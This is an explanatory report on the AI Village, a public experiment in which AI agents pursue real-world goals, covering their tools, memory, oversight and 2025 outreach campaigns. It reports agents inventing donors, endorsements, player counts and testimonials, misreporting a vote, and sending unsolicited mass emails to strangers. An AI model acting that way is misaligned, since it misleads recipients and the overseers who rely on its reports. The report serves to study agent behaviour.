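# Outbound actions of agents in the AI Village: emails, posts and events, and the rules that followed

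## The project and the access its agents were given

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI models from several companies work side by side on real-world goals. It has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each model runs as an agent, using software called a scaffold that supplies a prompt, tools and a memory, and carries out the actions the model chooses on a computer. The agents have raised money for charity, organized a gathering in a San Francisco park, sold T-shirts and written newsletters. Anyone can watch their screens on the project's website. Many of the goals need donors, customers, guests or readers, so the agents have written to people outside the project.

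Sage, a US charity, runs the AI Village through AI Digest, a site it opened in October 2023 to show people what current AI systems can do. Adam Binksmith directs Sage, Zak Miller built the first version of the scaffold, and Shoshannah Tekofsky writes most of the published analyses. The idea came in large part from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. In *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), he writes that he proposed it to Sage in August 2024 and admits that this gives him some bias. He gave $100,000 in mid-2025 and advises the project.

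The rest of the early money came from a small group of AI-safety funders. AI Digest's June 2025 fundraising page, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village* (an early name for the project), lists $550,000 from Open Philanthropy in the previous year for AI Digest as a whole, a $20,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $100,000 that the Foresight Institute expected to give to the Village itself. Among individual backers, Joel Becker directed $71,700 to the Village and Erik Jenner gave $25,000. Sage asked for between $0.8 million and $2.3 million to run AI Digest for a year, plus about $500,000 if the agents were to run around the clock. Kokotajlo's "wild guess" was that the AI safety field should spend $4 million a year on the project. Running costs have stayed far below that. In June 2026, computing and infrastructure cost roughly $10,000 a month.

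### Why the organizers use live goals

A benchmark sets a narrow problem in a controlled setting and scores the answer. Tekofsky argues in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that such scores leave out what happens when an agent gets a computer, an internet connection and an instruction as loose as "raise money for charity", including how it deals with ambiguity, what it does when it is stuck and whether it makes things up. Kokotajlo calls the project an "anti-benchmark" because nobody breaks the goal into steps for the agents, who have to work out what they can realistically achieve. He adds that agents in the Village can recruit humans to help them, as they could in ordinary life but not in most benchmarks.

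This is also why the agents have email. When the thank-you emails of December 2025 drew complaints, Binksmith explained that the organizers wanted to see how well agents could run a shop or put on an event, which they cannot do without a way to interact with the world. The software developer Simon Willison reprinted the explanation on his blog (Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*). The argument is reasonable, but giving agents email makes outsiders part of the experiment, since a goal like selling merchandise tests the agents only if real people receive the offers and react to them.

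Tekofsky describes the results as existence proofs, which show that an agent can do something but reveal little about how often it would. There is one running copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so a habit may come from the model or only from that copy's history. Agents also lead one another off course. A later article, *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026), compares the work to anthropology in a real village. Becker, one of the donors, had complained a year earlier that the sample was tiny and that he did not know how far to trust the set-up. The organizers partly addressed the concern about the set-up by running a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold, based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Over four months they noticed no major difference in competence, but they did not measure it, and the comparison does not address the small sample.

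### How an agent acts and remembers

*How the AI Village works*, a set of questions and answers by Binksmith from June 2026, describes the loop that every agent runs in. A turn begins when the project's server sends the model a prompt. The prompt opens with text by the organizers about the agent's situation and tools, including a reminder of the current goal. Next come the agent's memory, recent messages in the agents' group chat, and the agent's own recent actions with the reasoning it gave for them.

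The model replies in a fixed format that selects one tool, for example to click at certain coordinates, type text, run a command or post to the chat. The server executes the choice on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot and sends it in a new prompt, and the model picks its next action. Binksmith explained in a mid-2025 interview that Miller built this by modifying a demonstration Anthropic had released for letting Claude operate a computer (The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*). The principle was to keep the scaffold simple and interfere little with the models.

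Sending an email therefore takes many turns. Willison found that the agents use the ordinary Gmail web page, so filling in the address, subject and body and pressing Send are separate steps, and an agent may reason at length about which button to click. DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, instead uses Gmail from the command line through a script the organizers wrote. In both cases, the basic loop has no human between the model's choice of an action and the server's execution of it. A person now reviews the message beforehand if the agent follows its instructions and submits it for approval.

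Memory needs its own machinery because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window). In mid-2025 an agent could add a line to its notes after each chat message or computer session. By June 2026 the organizers had moved to a longer cycle:

- After every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to use a "consolidate" tool, which asks it to write down everything it wants to keep.
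- The new entry goes onto the end of the existing memory, and the agent starts a fresh session with only that memory and the most recent events in view.
- Once the memory passes a certain length, the agent has to rewrite it more briefly. The organizers reject absurdly short rewrites, so that the agent does not wipe out most of what it knows.

The agents' memory, including its mistakes, carries over indefinitely from one goal to the next. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, distinguishes plain forgetting from a fault that is harder to catch, in which an agent comes to treat a doubtful claim as settled (Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, August 2026). Within a session, the agent can check the claim against its action log, but after several rounds of shortening, only the conclusion is left in memory, without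 the original doubt.

Tekofsky's 2026 article describes how Gemini 3.1 distorted one of its own notes. It noticed that agents on some social media threads were talking to themselves in circles, and it sensibly noted which threads to avoid. When it later compressed its memory, the note became a warning that those threads were a danger to the agent itself and could cause "context collapse within the simulation".

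Human corrections can get lost in the same way. In one game the agents voted out a colleague after it had a technical failure, and an organizer told them the next day that the failure had been real. Kozobarich reports that one agent still recorded that the colleague had falsely claimed platform issues. This matters for outbound actions because an invented fact about a charity, for example, can stay in an agent's memory and appear in every message it writes afterwards. An organizer who corrects the fact in the chat cannot be certain that the agent will retain the correction.

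Agents can look things up by asking a second AI about a range of dates. The second AI reads the full chat transcript for that period and writes an answer. But agents first have to realize that something is missing, and Binksmith mentions some that forget they have a Twitter account and never post again.

### What the agents can reach

Each agent has its own Linux computer, rented in the cloud, and may install any program on it. An agent can also write and run its own software, including software that sends messages, so the organizers cannot close off every route to the outside by removing one tool. As Willison points out, an agent barred from its own mailbox could open a browser and register for a free one somewhere else.

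The browser gives agents access to the open web, so they can fill in a charity's contact form, write in a comment section or open a forum account unless the site blocks them. Reddit, for example, banned OpenAI's o1 model during the first fundraiser.

The organizers also set up a Google Workspace account for each agent when it joins. The account includes Gmail, with an agentvillage.org address that contains the model's name, such as claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org. The agent can email any address it finds or guesses. It can also use Google's document tools to share files with outsiders or send them questionnaires.

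Agents can also use the same account to join other websites, because many accept "Sign in with Google" in place of a new registration. Agents have used it to join Twitter, Substack (where they can publish newsletters) and Printful (which prints and ships goods to order). On services like these, an agent can address the public and take part in sales to real customers.

Each agent also has a GitHub account and belongs to the Village's GitHub organization, where the agents store their code. GitHub is a site where programmers share and work on code. Anyone with an ordinary account can report a problem with a stranger's software or propose a change to it, and someone who maintains that software then has to read the submission.

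The last item is a token for Cloudflare, a web hosting company. The GitHub organization holds the token, and all the agents use it to publish websites with databases. These sites can reach people who have never received an email from an agent, and the databases can store what visitors type in.

The agents lacked some ordinary resources. Tekofsky lists a phone and a budget among the things that o3, another OpenAI model, imagined it had in 2025, and Kokotajlo's wish list that year included something like bank accounts for the agents. The organizers once offered the agents a tool for asking humans to do tasks in the physical world, and encouraged them to think about uses for it. The agents planned a global scavenger hunt with buried time capsules and sensor readings, but by Kozobarich's account the plan was too unwieldy and fell apart within minutes.

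Since the organizers tightened their rules, agents have needed approval before contacting real people or posting on sites meant for humans. The agents kept their accounts. The restriction is an instruction in the prompt, and when the organizers reject a request, the agent gets another instruction not to go ahead.

Recipients can usually tell that an AI has written to them. Willison reproduces an email to the programmer Rob Pike that is signed with the model's name and a link to the project, and ends with a notice that begins "You are interacting with an AI system". The notice also says that conversations with the system are published online by default, and advises against sharing anything private. Willison also transcribes an email from GPT-5.2 to a teaching charity, which names the project and links to it. The notice does not appear in the transcribed text, so some emails may not have carried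 the full warning in a visible place.

When the notice is included, it arrives with the message, so recipients see it only once they are already in the conversation. A recipient who replies to complain, or to ask to be left alone, adds to a public record by default. The agent may not read the reply, since Binksmith says that today's agents are often too absorbed in their work to open incoming mail.

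### Growth and supervision

The project has grown a great deal since its first season.

| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Tekofsky |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | Tekofsky |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 | Binksmith |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | Kozobarich |

The schedule had increased to eight hours a day by July 2026, when the AI Village newsletter's copy of Binksmith's questions and answers listed it as 9am to 5pm Pacific time, though the same text still gives the old figure of 20 hours a week. By late August the organizers were also running 11 agents in a separate side village open to humans. Excluding these, the main group went from eight agent-hours per weekday in April 2025 to 216 in August 2026, a 27-fold increase. The models also improved over the same period, so the agents now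 finish more work per hour.

At first, any viewer could write in the group chat. Viewers helped agents when they got stuck, sent them on random errands and sometimes trolled them, and the agents began tracking which humans they could trust. Binksmith thinks that the early models, which were poor at using a computer and at deciding what to do, would have made no progress without this help. The organizers closed the chat once newer models could manage alone. Binksmith says it was open from April to August 2025, whereas Tekofsky says it closed midway through a merchandise-selling competition that began in late June. By either account, the chat was open during the charity fundraiser and the San Francisco park event of spring 2025, which were joint efforts with the audience. After the closure, it is much easier to credit or blame the agents for what they sent, although they can still pick up ideas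 from websites and from people who email them.

The organizers try hard not to interfere. In a 20-hour week they typically send one message to start the goal and perhaps one to four more to steer it. They step in to fix technical faults and to explain parts of the scaffold that have understandably confused an agent. They sometimes also step in when agents have wandered far from the goal, but they may let them continue to see where it leads. They have intervened on behalf of outsiders too. In September 2025, when the agents designed an experiment and recruited 39 people for it, the organizers stopped them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

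Such a step depends on somebody noticing the problem, and Binksmith acknowledges that the agents' output contains much that the organizers never notice or look into. Limited oversight makes sense for a study of autonomy, but until the organizers began approving messages, it meant that people outside the project could receive an agent's email that no human had read.

### The records

The timeline on AI Digest's site is the quickest introduction to the project's history, with a sentence or two on each goal. But AI models write these summaries, and those for 2025 are labeled as produced by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and possibly inaccurate. The summary of the park event, for instance, gives about 25 guests, while the organizers' own articles give 23.

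The replay is better evidence because it preserves the agents' screens, messages and stated reasoning day by day, in enough detail for an outsider to check what happened. Willison could not easily find the email to Pike by browsing, so he saved the data that day's page loads in the background, searched it, and pieced together the sequence of events almost minute by minute.

In June 2026 the organizers also opened more than a year of full transcripts to researchers through the data-sharing site Hugging Face. MATS's *AI Village*, the description of a research stream at a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that the material contains thousands of hours of reasoning, messages and actions from over 20 agents. More recently, AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* announced grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people who study the data and write up their findings.

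The agents' own statements in these records can be false. The organizers reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning from 2025 and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting an action it had never taken. A screenshot of a sent email is therefore stronger evidence than an agent's message that it has emailed a charity, though the screenshot does not prove that the address existed.

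## Raising money for charity in spring 2025

The agents' first goal was to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. They worked on it for 38 days, from 2 April to 9 May 2025, and raised $1,984. They tried a donation page, Twitter, Reddit, a discussion forum and emails to the press. Many of these attempts failed before reaching anyone.

### The agents and their choice

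The first four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI. As newer models came out, the organizers replaced all except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took part throughout. According to AI Digest, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on 15 April, o3 replaced o1 on 16 April, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky rates Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly the best of the group. She ranks GPT-4o last because it kept pausing itself for reasons the organizers could not work out.

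The agents picked Helen Keller International on the first day. GPT-4o had leaned towards the World Wildlife Fund, according to AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, a profile page in which an AI model sums up the agent's time in the project. But the group wanted a cost-effective charity, and o1 built a spreadsheet to compare the candidates, according to Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village*. The agents relied on GiveWell, an organization that estimates how much good a charity does per dollar. From then on, they repeated the figure of $3,500 per life saved through vitamin A supplements for young children.

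The agents opened a second campaign, for Malaria Consortium, because restrictions on cross-border giving prevented supporters in the European Union from donating to the Helen Keller campaign. Malaria Consortium gives children preventive malaria drugs. GiveWell's estimate for these drugs was also about $3,500 per life saved, and the agents set a target of $3,500 for each charity.

### The donation pages

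Both campaigns ran on JustGiving, a site where anyone can collect money for a registered charity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to open a page at the same time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet got stuck at the box that asks visitors to confirm they are not a robot. Tekofsky describes the Claude models as refusing to tick such boxes. According to AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, viewers told the agent that the decision was its own, and it tried several times but concluded each time that it could not complete the check. It is therefore unclear to what extent the agent was unwilling to tick the box or unable to.

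JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* names "Claude Sonnet" as the fundraiser, but the appeal doesn't explain that Claude is an AI model. On JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, by contrast, the agents introduce themselves as a team of AI agents and present the campaign as the first fundraiser led by AI. That page also carries a notice to donors from the platform that the charity has neither consented to the appeal nor reviewed its text. JustGiving allows such appeals, so the agents could raise money in an organization's name without first getting an answer from anyone who worked there.

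GPT-4o tried to add a cryptocurrency donation option. It spent days on a digital wallet's PIN setup screen, never managed to enter a PIN, and eventually installed a different wallet.

### Twitter and the forum

The agents kept up a campaign on only one social network, Twitter, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did nearly all of the work. It opened the account in the first week and posted regular updates, though slowly. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* mentions that the agent spent three computer sessions documenting plans for updates before it posted one. On 14 April the agents held a question-and-answer session on Twitter, which GPT-4o helped to monitor. By 23 April the account had 177 followers.

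Near the end of the campaign, Claude 3.7 Sonnet posted a series about "Mosquito Executives", written in the voice of panicking managers whose company was suffering because of donations to fight malaria ("Team, our Q2 projections are DISASTROUS"). According to AI Digest, the series got the best engagement of the campaign.

The other agents did worse. GPT-4.1 agreed to create a Twitter account but didn't follow through. When o1 tried to log in to an existing account, Twitter blocked it with the message "Suspicious login prevented" and required a text message or a backup code. The agents had no phone. By the last day, their two Twitter accounts were both suspended or inaccessible.

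The agents also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to direct money and work to where they do the most good. It was a sensible choice because many of its readers already knew GiveWell's estimates. On 9 May the agents posted *🚨 Last Chance to Make a Difference! 🚨*, in which they gave the state of both campaigns and asked readers to donate and share the links. A commenter suggested not donating through JustGiving because of press reports about the platform.

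### Reddit

The agents divided the social networks among themselves, and o1 got Reddit. It planned to comment until it had enough "karma", the points that users earn when others vote for their contributions, and then to post about the fundraiser in forums where it might find donors. A careful human newcomer would do the same, but o1 carried out the plan poorly. AI Digest's *o1* reports five attempts before a comment went up, in a thread that compared o1 favorably with another OpenAI model. In the comment, o1 introduced itself, thanked people for the mention and offered to answer questions.

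Reddit then suspended the account for being a bot, before o1 had made any of the posts that the comments were meant to prepare for. GPT-4o tried to reach the site on several days, but Reddit's network security blocked it every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported both problems to the organizers' help address, and the agents concentrated on Twitter instead.

### Email

The agents had planned to write to journalists and donors, and each had a working email account. But on several days, several of them could not fill in Gmail's form correctly. They typed the subject line into the recipient field and the message into the subject field.

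o1 had the most trouble, trying for six days to send one press release with a PDF attached. It would correct the recipient and lose the subject line, or open the window for inserting photos instead of the one for attaching files. In one session it typed the right address for the Swiss newspaper *Blick*, but Gmail treated the subject as another recipient and the email never went out. Meanwhile, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stuck on the press release itself. For days it kept announcing that it had just finished the draft, and it couldn't stop even when it noticed that it was repeating itself.

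Some of the addresses did not exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank the donors because thanks are known to bring in more donations. It wrote the whole email without considering whether it could contact them, then made up an address to send it to. A human had to tell it that the address was invented and that troubleshooting would not help. Something similar may have happened with press@localnews.com, which looks like a placeholder rather than a newsroom's address. On 15 April, in one of its last sessions, o1 searched its quarantined mail for a bounce message from that address, but the session's title alone does not show who had written there, or when.

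A few emails did go out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's message to the organizers about Reddit arrived after a couple of restarts. Tekofsky says Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent out a press release, but not who received it, and there is little sign that it brought any coverage. TechCrunch wrote about the project, but according to AI Digest, the reporters approached the organizers and interviewed Binksmith. On the final day, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported emailing someone who had already offered one unit of the cryptocurrency Solana for the malaria campaign.

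### The total and the donors

The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for Malaria Consortium, for a total of $1,984, or 28% of their combined target of $7,000. The organizers reported the same split in their recap and the same total in their timeline. In April 2026, agents working on a repeat of the fundraiser believed they only had to beat $232, a number they had taken from a single page, and Binksmith told them the true total was $1,984 (AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026)). The donation pages add up to $1,983.26, because the malaria page shows $502.26 where the agents wrote $503.

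Donations did not come in evenly. The agents' saved memories, together with the public posts, give a rough picture:

| Date in 2025 | Raised so far | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 9 April | $300 | Binksmith |
| About 16 April | $400 | o1's memory, in AI Digest |
| 23 April | about $1,700 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory, in AI Digest |
| 9 May | $1,984 | the agents' final appeal |

The figure for 23 April is approximate because the agent's note lists a total of $1,678, but its amounts for the two charities add up to $1,704. If o1's note was up to date, about two-thirds of the money arrived within one week in mid-April. Tekofsky's recap does not explain the jump.

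After that week, donations to the Helen Keller page nearly stopped. Between 23 April and 9 May it gained $30 and went from 16 supporters to 17. The malaria page's total roughly doubled in the same period, from $253 to $503. The agents' most popular posts, mosquito jokes about malaria, appeared in those weeks and may have brought in some or, at most, all of that $250 increase.

The final appeal lists 17 supporters for one charity and 9 for the other. The average donation across these 26 supporters was about $76, though anyone who gave to both charities would be counted twice.

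People watching the agents were the main source of donations in 2025, according to a comparison of the two fundraisers written a year later (Tekofsky). The few details about individual donors fit this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory lists four gifts to Malaria Consortium. Two are under names like ImaginativeLocust and HorribleSwan, the style of name viewers had in the project's chat. Two came with messages, "Good work, agents!" and "Good job Claude!", which praise the agents and don't mention malaria. Another viewer, ConvincingLark, proposed to match donations at 200%, up to $60.

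The organizers' audience was also far larger than the one the agents built. By early June 2025, AI Digest had about 15,000 mailing list subscribers, and its Twitter account had grown from about 800 to 3,800 followers in some ten weeks. Donors had probably heard of the experiment before they heard of the charity. Some strangers may have donated after seeing a tweet, but JustGiving's public pages do not show how donors arrived. The $1,984 is therefore not a good measure of how well AI agents can persuade people who have never heard of them.

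o1 invented a group of donors. When Binksmith pressed it about the fundraising strategy and its "major donors", o1 described three philanthropists who had supported the charity before and a family foundation interested in global health. When Binksmith asked further, o1 said it was not at liberty to confirm or deny any identities. The claim did little harm there, since o1 made it to an organizer who had reason to doubt it, in a chat that anyone could read. In a public appeal, it would have given people false information about who was backing the campaign.

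### What the viewers did

The chat was still open, so the agents always had help from viewers who came to them. These viewers donated, corrected mistakes and suggested things to do. Tekofsky partly attributes the 2026 fundraiser's lower total to the loss of this help, so the 2025 result was not entirely the agents' own work.

Viewers also wasted much of the agents' time with unrelated requests. Within the first day, a viewer had o1 playing Wordle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet built an Arkanoid game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet watched cat videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote maths exercises in Spanish for someone's daughter. One viewer asked for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw. Others got the agents to try to set up a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for pornography, and the organizers introduced chat moderation earlier than planned.

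The agents differed in how readily they went along with viewers' requests. GPT-4o tried to help with practically everything, including a troll's request to download a Pokémon emulator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned down requests for controversial tweets and went back to the fundraiser. This mattered for people outside the project because the agents had public accounts, and viewers could try to spread their own messages through them.

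### Why so few strangers heard from the agents

The organizers had no rule at this stage against unsolicited messages, and the agents planned to send them. They drafted a press release for newsrooms, and on its last full day o1 had a session for finding and contacting more local media outlets. They also planned to post in Reddit forums whose members had never heard of them. If all of this had worked, a fair number of journalists and Reddit users would have received unsolicited appeals from an AI in April 2025.

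Much of the agents' outreach failed because they were not good enough at using a computer. Emails that stayed in the drafts folder or went to made-up addresses bothered nobody, unless an address happened to belong to someone. The agents also put much of their effort into writing plans, donation trackers and progress reports for one another, then struggled for days to share them, until the organizers urged them to do something else.

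Reddit and Twitter stopped other attempts with bot detection, login checks and suspensions. These measures protect the platforms' users whatever an agent intends, but email had no comparable safeguards. Once an agent could put an address in the right field, it could email a stranger. By 24 April the organizers had replaced three of the four original models, including o1, with newer ones.

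## Emails to charities and game journalists in autumn 2025

By October 2025, most of the agents could send email without much trouble. On 20 October, Binksmith told them to "reduce global poverty as much as you can", and on 3 November the goal became to "create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle". Neither goal mentioned email, but for each one the agents built something, found that hardly anyone was using it, and sent many emails to strangers to promote it. Most of these emails contained errors or invented facts.

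### A benefits tool in search of users

For the poverty goal, the agents soon settled on a benefits screener, a website that asks visitors a few questions and tells them which government programs they may qualify for. o3 and GPT-5 listed programs in a spreadsheet, from food assistance in the United States to Bolsa Família, Brazil's payments to poor families. Other agents turned the eligibility rules into code. Getting the screener online took the rest of the week. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agents spent all of Friday checking the same broken site. At the start of the second week, Binksmith suggested that they divide the work. Claude Opus 4.1 then built a separate, working screener that covered more than 15 programs in six countries but required a password.

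To publicize the tool, the agents prepared a Reddit campaign, with a different post for each forum and links that would track clicks. Reddit's network security blocked every attempt to post, as it had blocked GPT-4o in the spring, and Miller told the agents there might be no human helpers to post for them. On 28 October, Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered an immediate switch to emailing charities.

The agents ranked the charities in three tiers and divided the writing among themselves. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in extreme poverty, was in the top tier, and Oxfam was in the second. By the end of the day they had contacted more than 50 organizations. None had agreed by the next day, when the agents sent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines and wrote to at least 20 more organizations. The agents' own goal was due to end that Friday, which may explain the hurry, but some of the charities'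 automatic replies had promised an answer within five business days.

The agents spent the last day trying and failing to add two missing spaces to a configuration file. According to *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, by late November they were still spending most of their time trying to repair code left over from the poverty goal.

### The word game

For the second goal, the agents copied Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, another summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes a first week of technical trouble before the agents' version, Connections Daily, had a stable website. On 10 November, after being advised to stop waiting and make the game popular, the agents began a mass mailing that they called a "Chaotic Swarm", which lasted until 14 November.

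The agents sent emails about a word game to game journalists, podcast hosts, schools, technology publications and, above all, wellness programs at healthcare organizations. The organizers mention only the journalists and podcast hosts. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone sent about 60 emails to healthcare addresses. The agents had noticed that emails to "wellness@" followed by an organization's domain almost never bounced, so they favored those addresses. They seem to have picked hospitals at least partly because the emails appeared to get through, regardless of whether anyone there was interested in the game.

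### How many emails, and how many readers

The figure usually cited for the two campaigns, 300 emails, comes from Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* and covers four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first version of the article, dated 21 November, Tekofsky wrote that they sent about 300 emails in two weeks. Willison was still quoting that wording on 26 December, so Tekofsky probably corrected it later. In the current version, the agents "attempted to send" about 300 emails, and only a few dozen reached a person.

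She had written in the first version that the agents invented most of the addresses, but a reader could still easily have pictured 300 annoyed recipients, when the real number was perhaps 30 to 50.

The other available figures do not fit together neatly:

| Emails | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by the four Claude agents, both goals | about 300 | Tekofsky |
| Emails that reached a person | a few dozen | Tekofsky |
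| Emails to charities by 30 October | 60–70 or more | AI Digest |
| Emails about the game, 10–14 November | 120–150 | AI Digest |
| Emails by GPT-5 and by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 each | Tekofsky |

AI Digest's two figures add up to between 180 and 220, well short of 300. The difference may be follow-ups and failed attempts that the agents left out of their own tallies, but neither source explains it. Tekofsky's total is probably the better count of attempts, because she examined the emails themselves, while AI Digest's figures come from AI-written summaries.

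Accounts also conflict over delivery. The agents reported that all 60 healthcare emails arrived, as did 23 of the 29 that Opus 4.1 sent to technology and gaming addresses. The total of 83 is more than a few dozen. However, the agents counted an email as delivered if no bounce message came back. Some mail servers accept anything sent to their domain and discard undeliverable messages without sending a bounce, so an invented address can look valid.

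The game's visitor statistics also suggest that few people read the emails. The agents were pleased with a click-through rate of 29% for healthcare, which on 60 emails would mean about 17 clicks. But the site had only 25 visitors in total, and the agents traced 45% to 57% of the traffic to email, or roughly 11 to 14 visitors. Some visitors may have clicked twice. Some clicks may have come from agents testing their own links, or from security software that opens links automatically, so even 25 could be more than the number of real players.

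AI Digest's timeline reports "zero responses" from more than 50 charities. The longer summary behind that entry reports no *substantive* responses and mentions a polite refusal from Heifer International, which gives livestock and training to poor farming families. Tekofsky found two refusals, from two different people at Heifer, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Sonnet 4.5. Her count is the better one, because "zero" is true only of organizations that showed any interest.

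### How a refusal became an endorsement

According to Tekofsky, Heifer told Sonnet 4.5 only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. The reply did not suggest that anyone at Heifer had opened the screener. Opus 4.1 also received a refusal and understood it as one.

Sonnet 4.5 did not. In its reasoning, it noted that Heifer had declined, but it also took the reply as a sign of engagement and concluded that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". This first error looks like an ordinary bad inference. A person who answers an unsolicited email has presumably read some of it, but may not have tested the product.

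The second step took place in the group chat, where Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "declined" the tool but had also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for winning people over by showing them that others have already approved. An agent that read only this message could not know that "validated" was based on a guess about a rejection letter.

Opus 4.1 had a way to know, because the saved memory it could see whenever it wrote an email contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof and Opus 4.1's own record of the refusal. An early email mentioned both the refusal and the social proof. Tens of emails later, Opus 4.1 was describing the screener as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

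The other Claude agents added details of their own:

- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable", and told GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast it loaded. In fact o3 had run those tests. In another email the tester was Heifer's Senior Director.
- Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the screener, and that the agents were bringing one or two other charities on board.
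- Claude 3.7 Sonnet made much the same claims about Heifer, and added that the charity had "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs".

Some of this may be confusion about which agent did what. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes the Claude agents as bad at telling one another apart, because they do not consistently use the model's size and version number to identify which Claude acted. Such an agent could easily merge two exchanges with Heifer into one. This confusion would not explain the addiction programs or the global deployment, which no agent had carried out and no charity had mentioned.

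The error also appears in the project's public timeline. Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary of the goal says that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener", a conclusion first drawn by the agent running on the same model. Someone who learned about the campaign only from the timeline would get a mild version of the false claim.

All this happened from 28 to 30 October. The agents told other charities, for whom Heifer's name would carry weight, that Heifer was rolling out their software worldwide, although it had politely declined. Tekofsky does not mention any correction to those charities or to Heifer. The practical damage was probably small, since most of the emails went nowhere and no charity took up the offer.

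### Invented players and testimonials

Sonnet 4.5's misreading may not fully explain the Heifer story, because the same agents also gradually became less truthful in the game campaign, which began without any misread reply. Tekofsky found that this took about five to ten emails.

Sonnet 4.5 told Wanderbots, who runs a video channel about games, that it had followed the channel "for years", although it had joined the Village only about six weeks earlier, on 30 September.

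Haiku 4.5 insisted that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. This may be a distorted version of its own mailing list, since it had written to dozens of healthcare organizations. Heifer's reply had turned into a review in a similar way. Opus 4.1 told recipients that many teachers were already using the puzzle as a warm-up or a "brain break". Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers and numbers of players.

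The invented numbers are easy to compare with the facts, because the agents had visitor statistics and were studying them closely that week. The true total was in the low twenties. That number would not have impressed a journalist, but the agents could have left it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning at that point contained only the phrase "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". In other words, it had identified what a persuasive email should include there and invented numbers to provide it.

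Tekofsky estimates that most of the 300 emails contained factual errors, hallucinations or possibly lies. In her later review of the year, she says more strongly that a majority contained fabricated claims about charity partnerships and use of the game. A wrong job title would count under the first description but not the second. She gives no exact count for either.

### Other models

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all truthful. GPT-5 also wrote seven, and repeated the exaggerations about Heifer along with made-up endorsements. o3 wrote none. On this basis, Tekofsky calls Gemini the most honest agent in the Village so far, and answers "maybe" to whether the Claude agents are really worse than the others.

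If the Claude agents usually needed five to ten game emails before they started inventing things, seven emails from Gemini may have been too few for the problem to show. Gemini also had less opportunity to repeat the Heifer story. According to AI Digest, it spent the days of the charity campaign locked out of its email and trying workarounds, so its seven emails probably date from the game campaign. GPT-5's seven emails are more informative because they show that a model from another company could pick up the false claim and pass it on. Tekofsky thinks GPT-5 would plausibly have gone further if it had sent dozens.

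o3's clean record in outreach is no evidence of honesty, and Tekofsky doubts that its emails would have been truthful. The agent often invented placeholder data when it could not find the real thing, and later forgot that it had done so. When asked to build a personal website, it made up an entire human being called Alex Doe. It also reported the result of a vote on its own leadership without checking, in its own favor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked at the actual numbers and found that 9 of the 13 votes had gone against o3.

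### Did the agents lie?

Tekofsky says nobody knows what the agents intended, so she declines to call the false claims lies. She reports that by November, after running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, the organizers had not noticed any case in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it would lie and then did so.

That finding stands for the outreach emails, but the organizers later overturned it for the Village as a whole, when they reviewed the year's reasoning summaries and found the 64 cases in which agents stated an intent to fabricate. Tekofsky does not connect those cases to Heifer or to the game.

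Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are about to lie. *Trilemma* (2026), a paper on how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and getting a task done, describes a case in its appendix where a colleague has privately admitted that she would fail at one of two assignments. The model Kimi K3 takes that assignment itself and tells the group that it wants to build its skills there. In its reasoning beforehand, it calls this explanation "a white lie, but a professionally normal one". The organizers found nothing like this behind the Claude agents' emails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's phrase about traction metrics shows what the numbers were for, but not whether the agent noticed that it had made them up.

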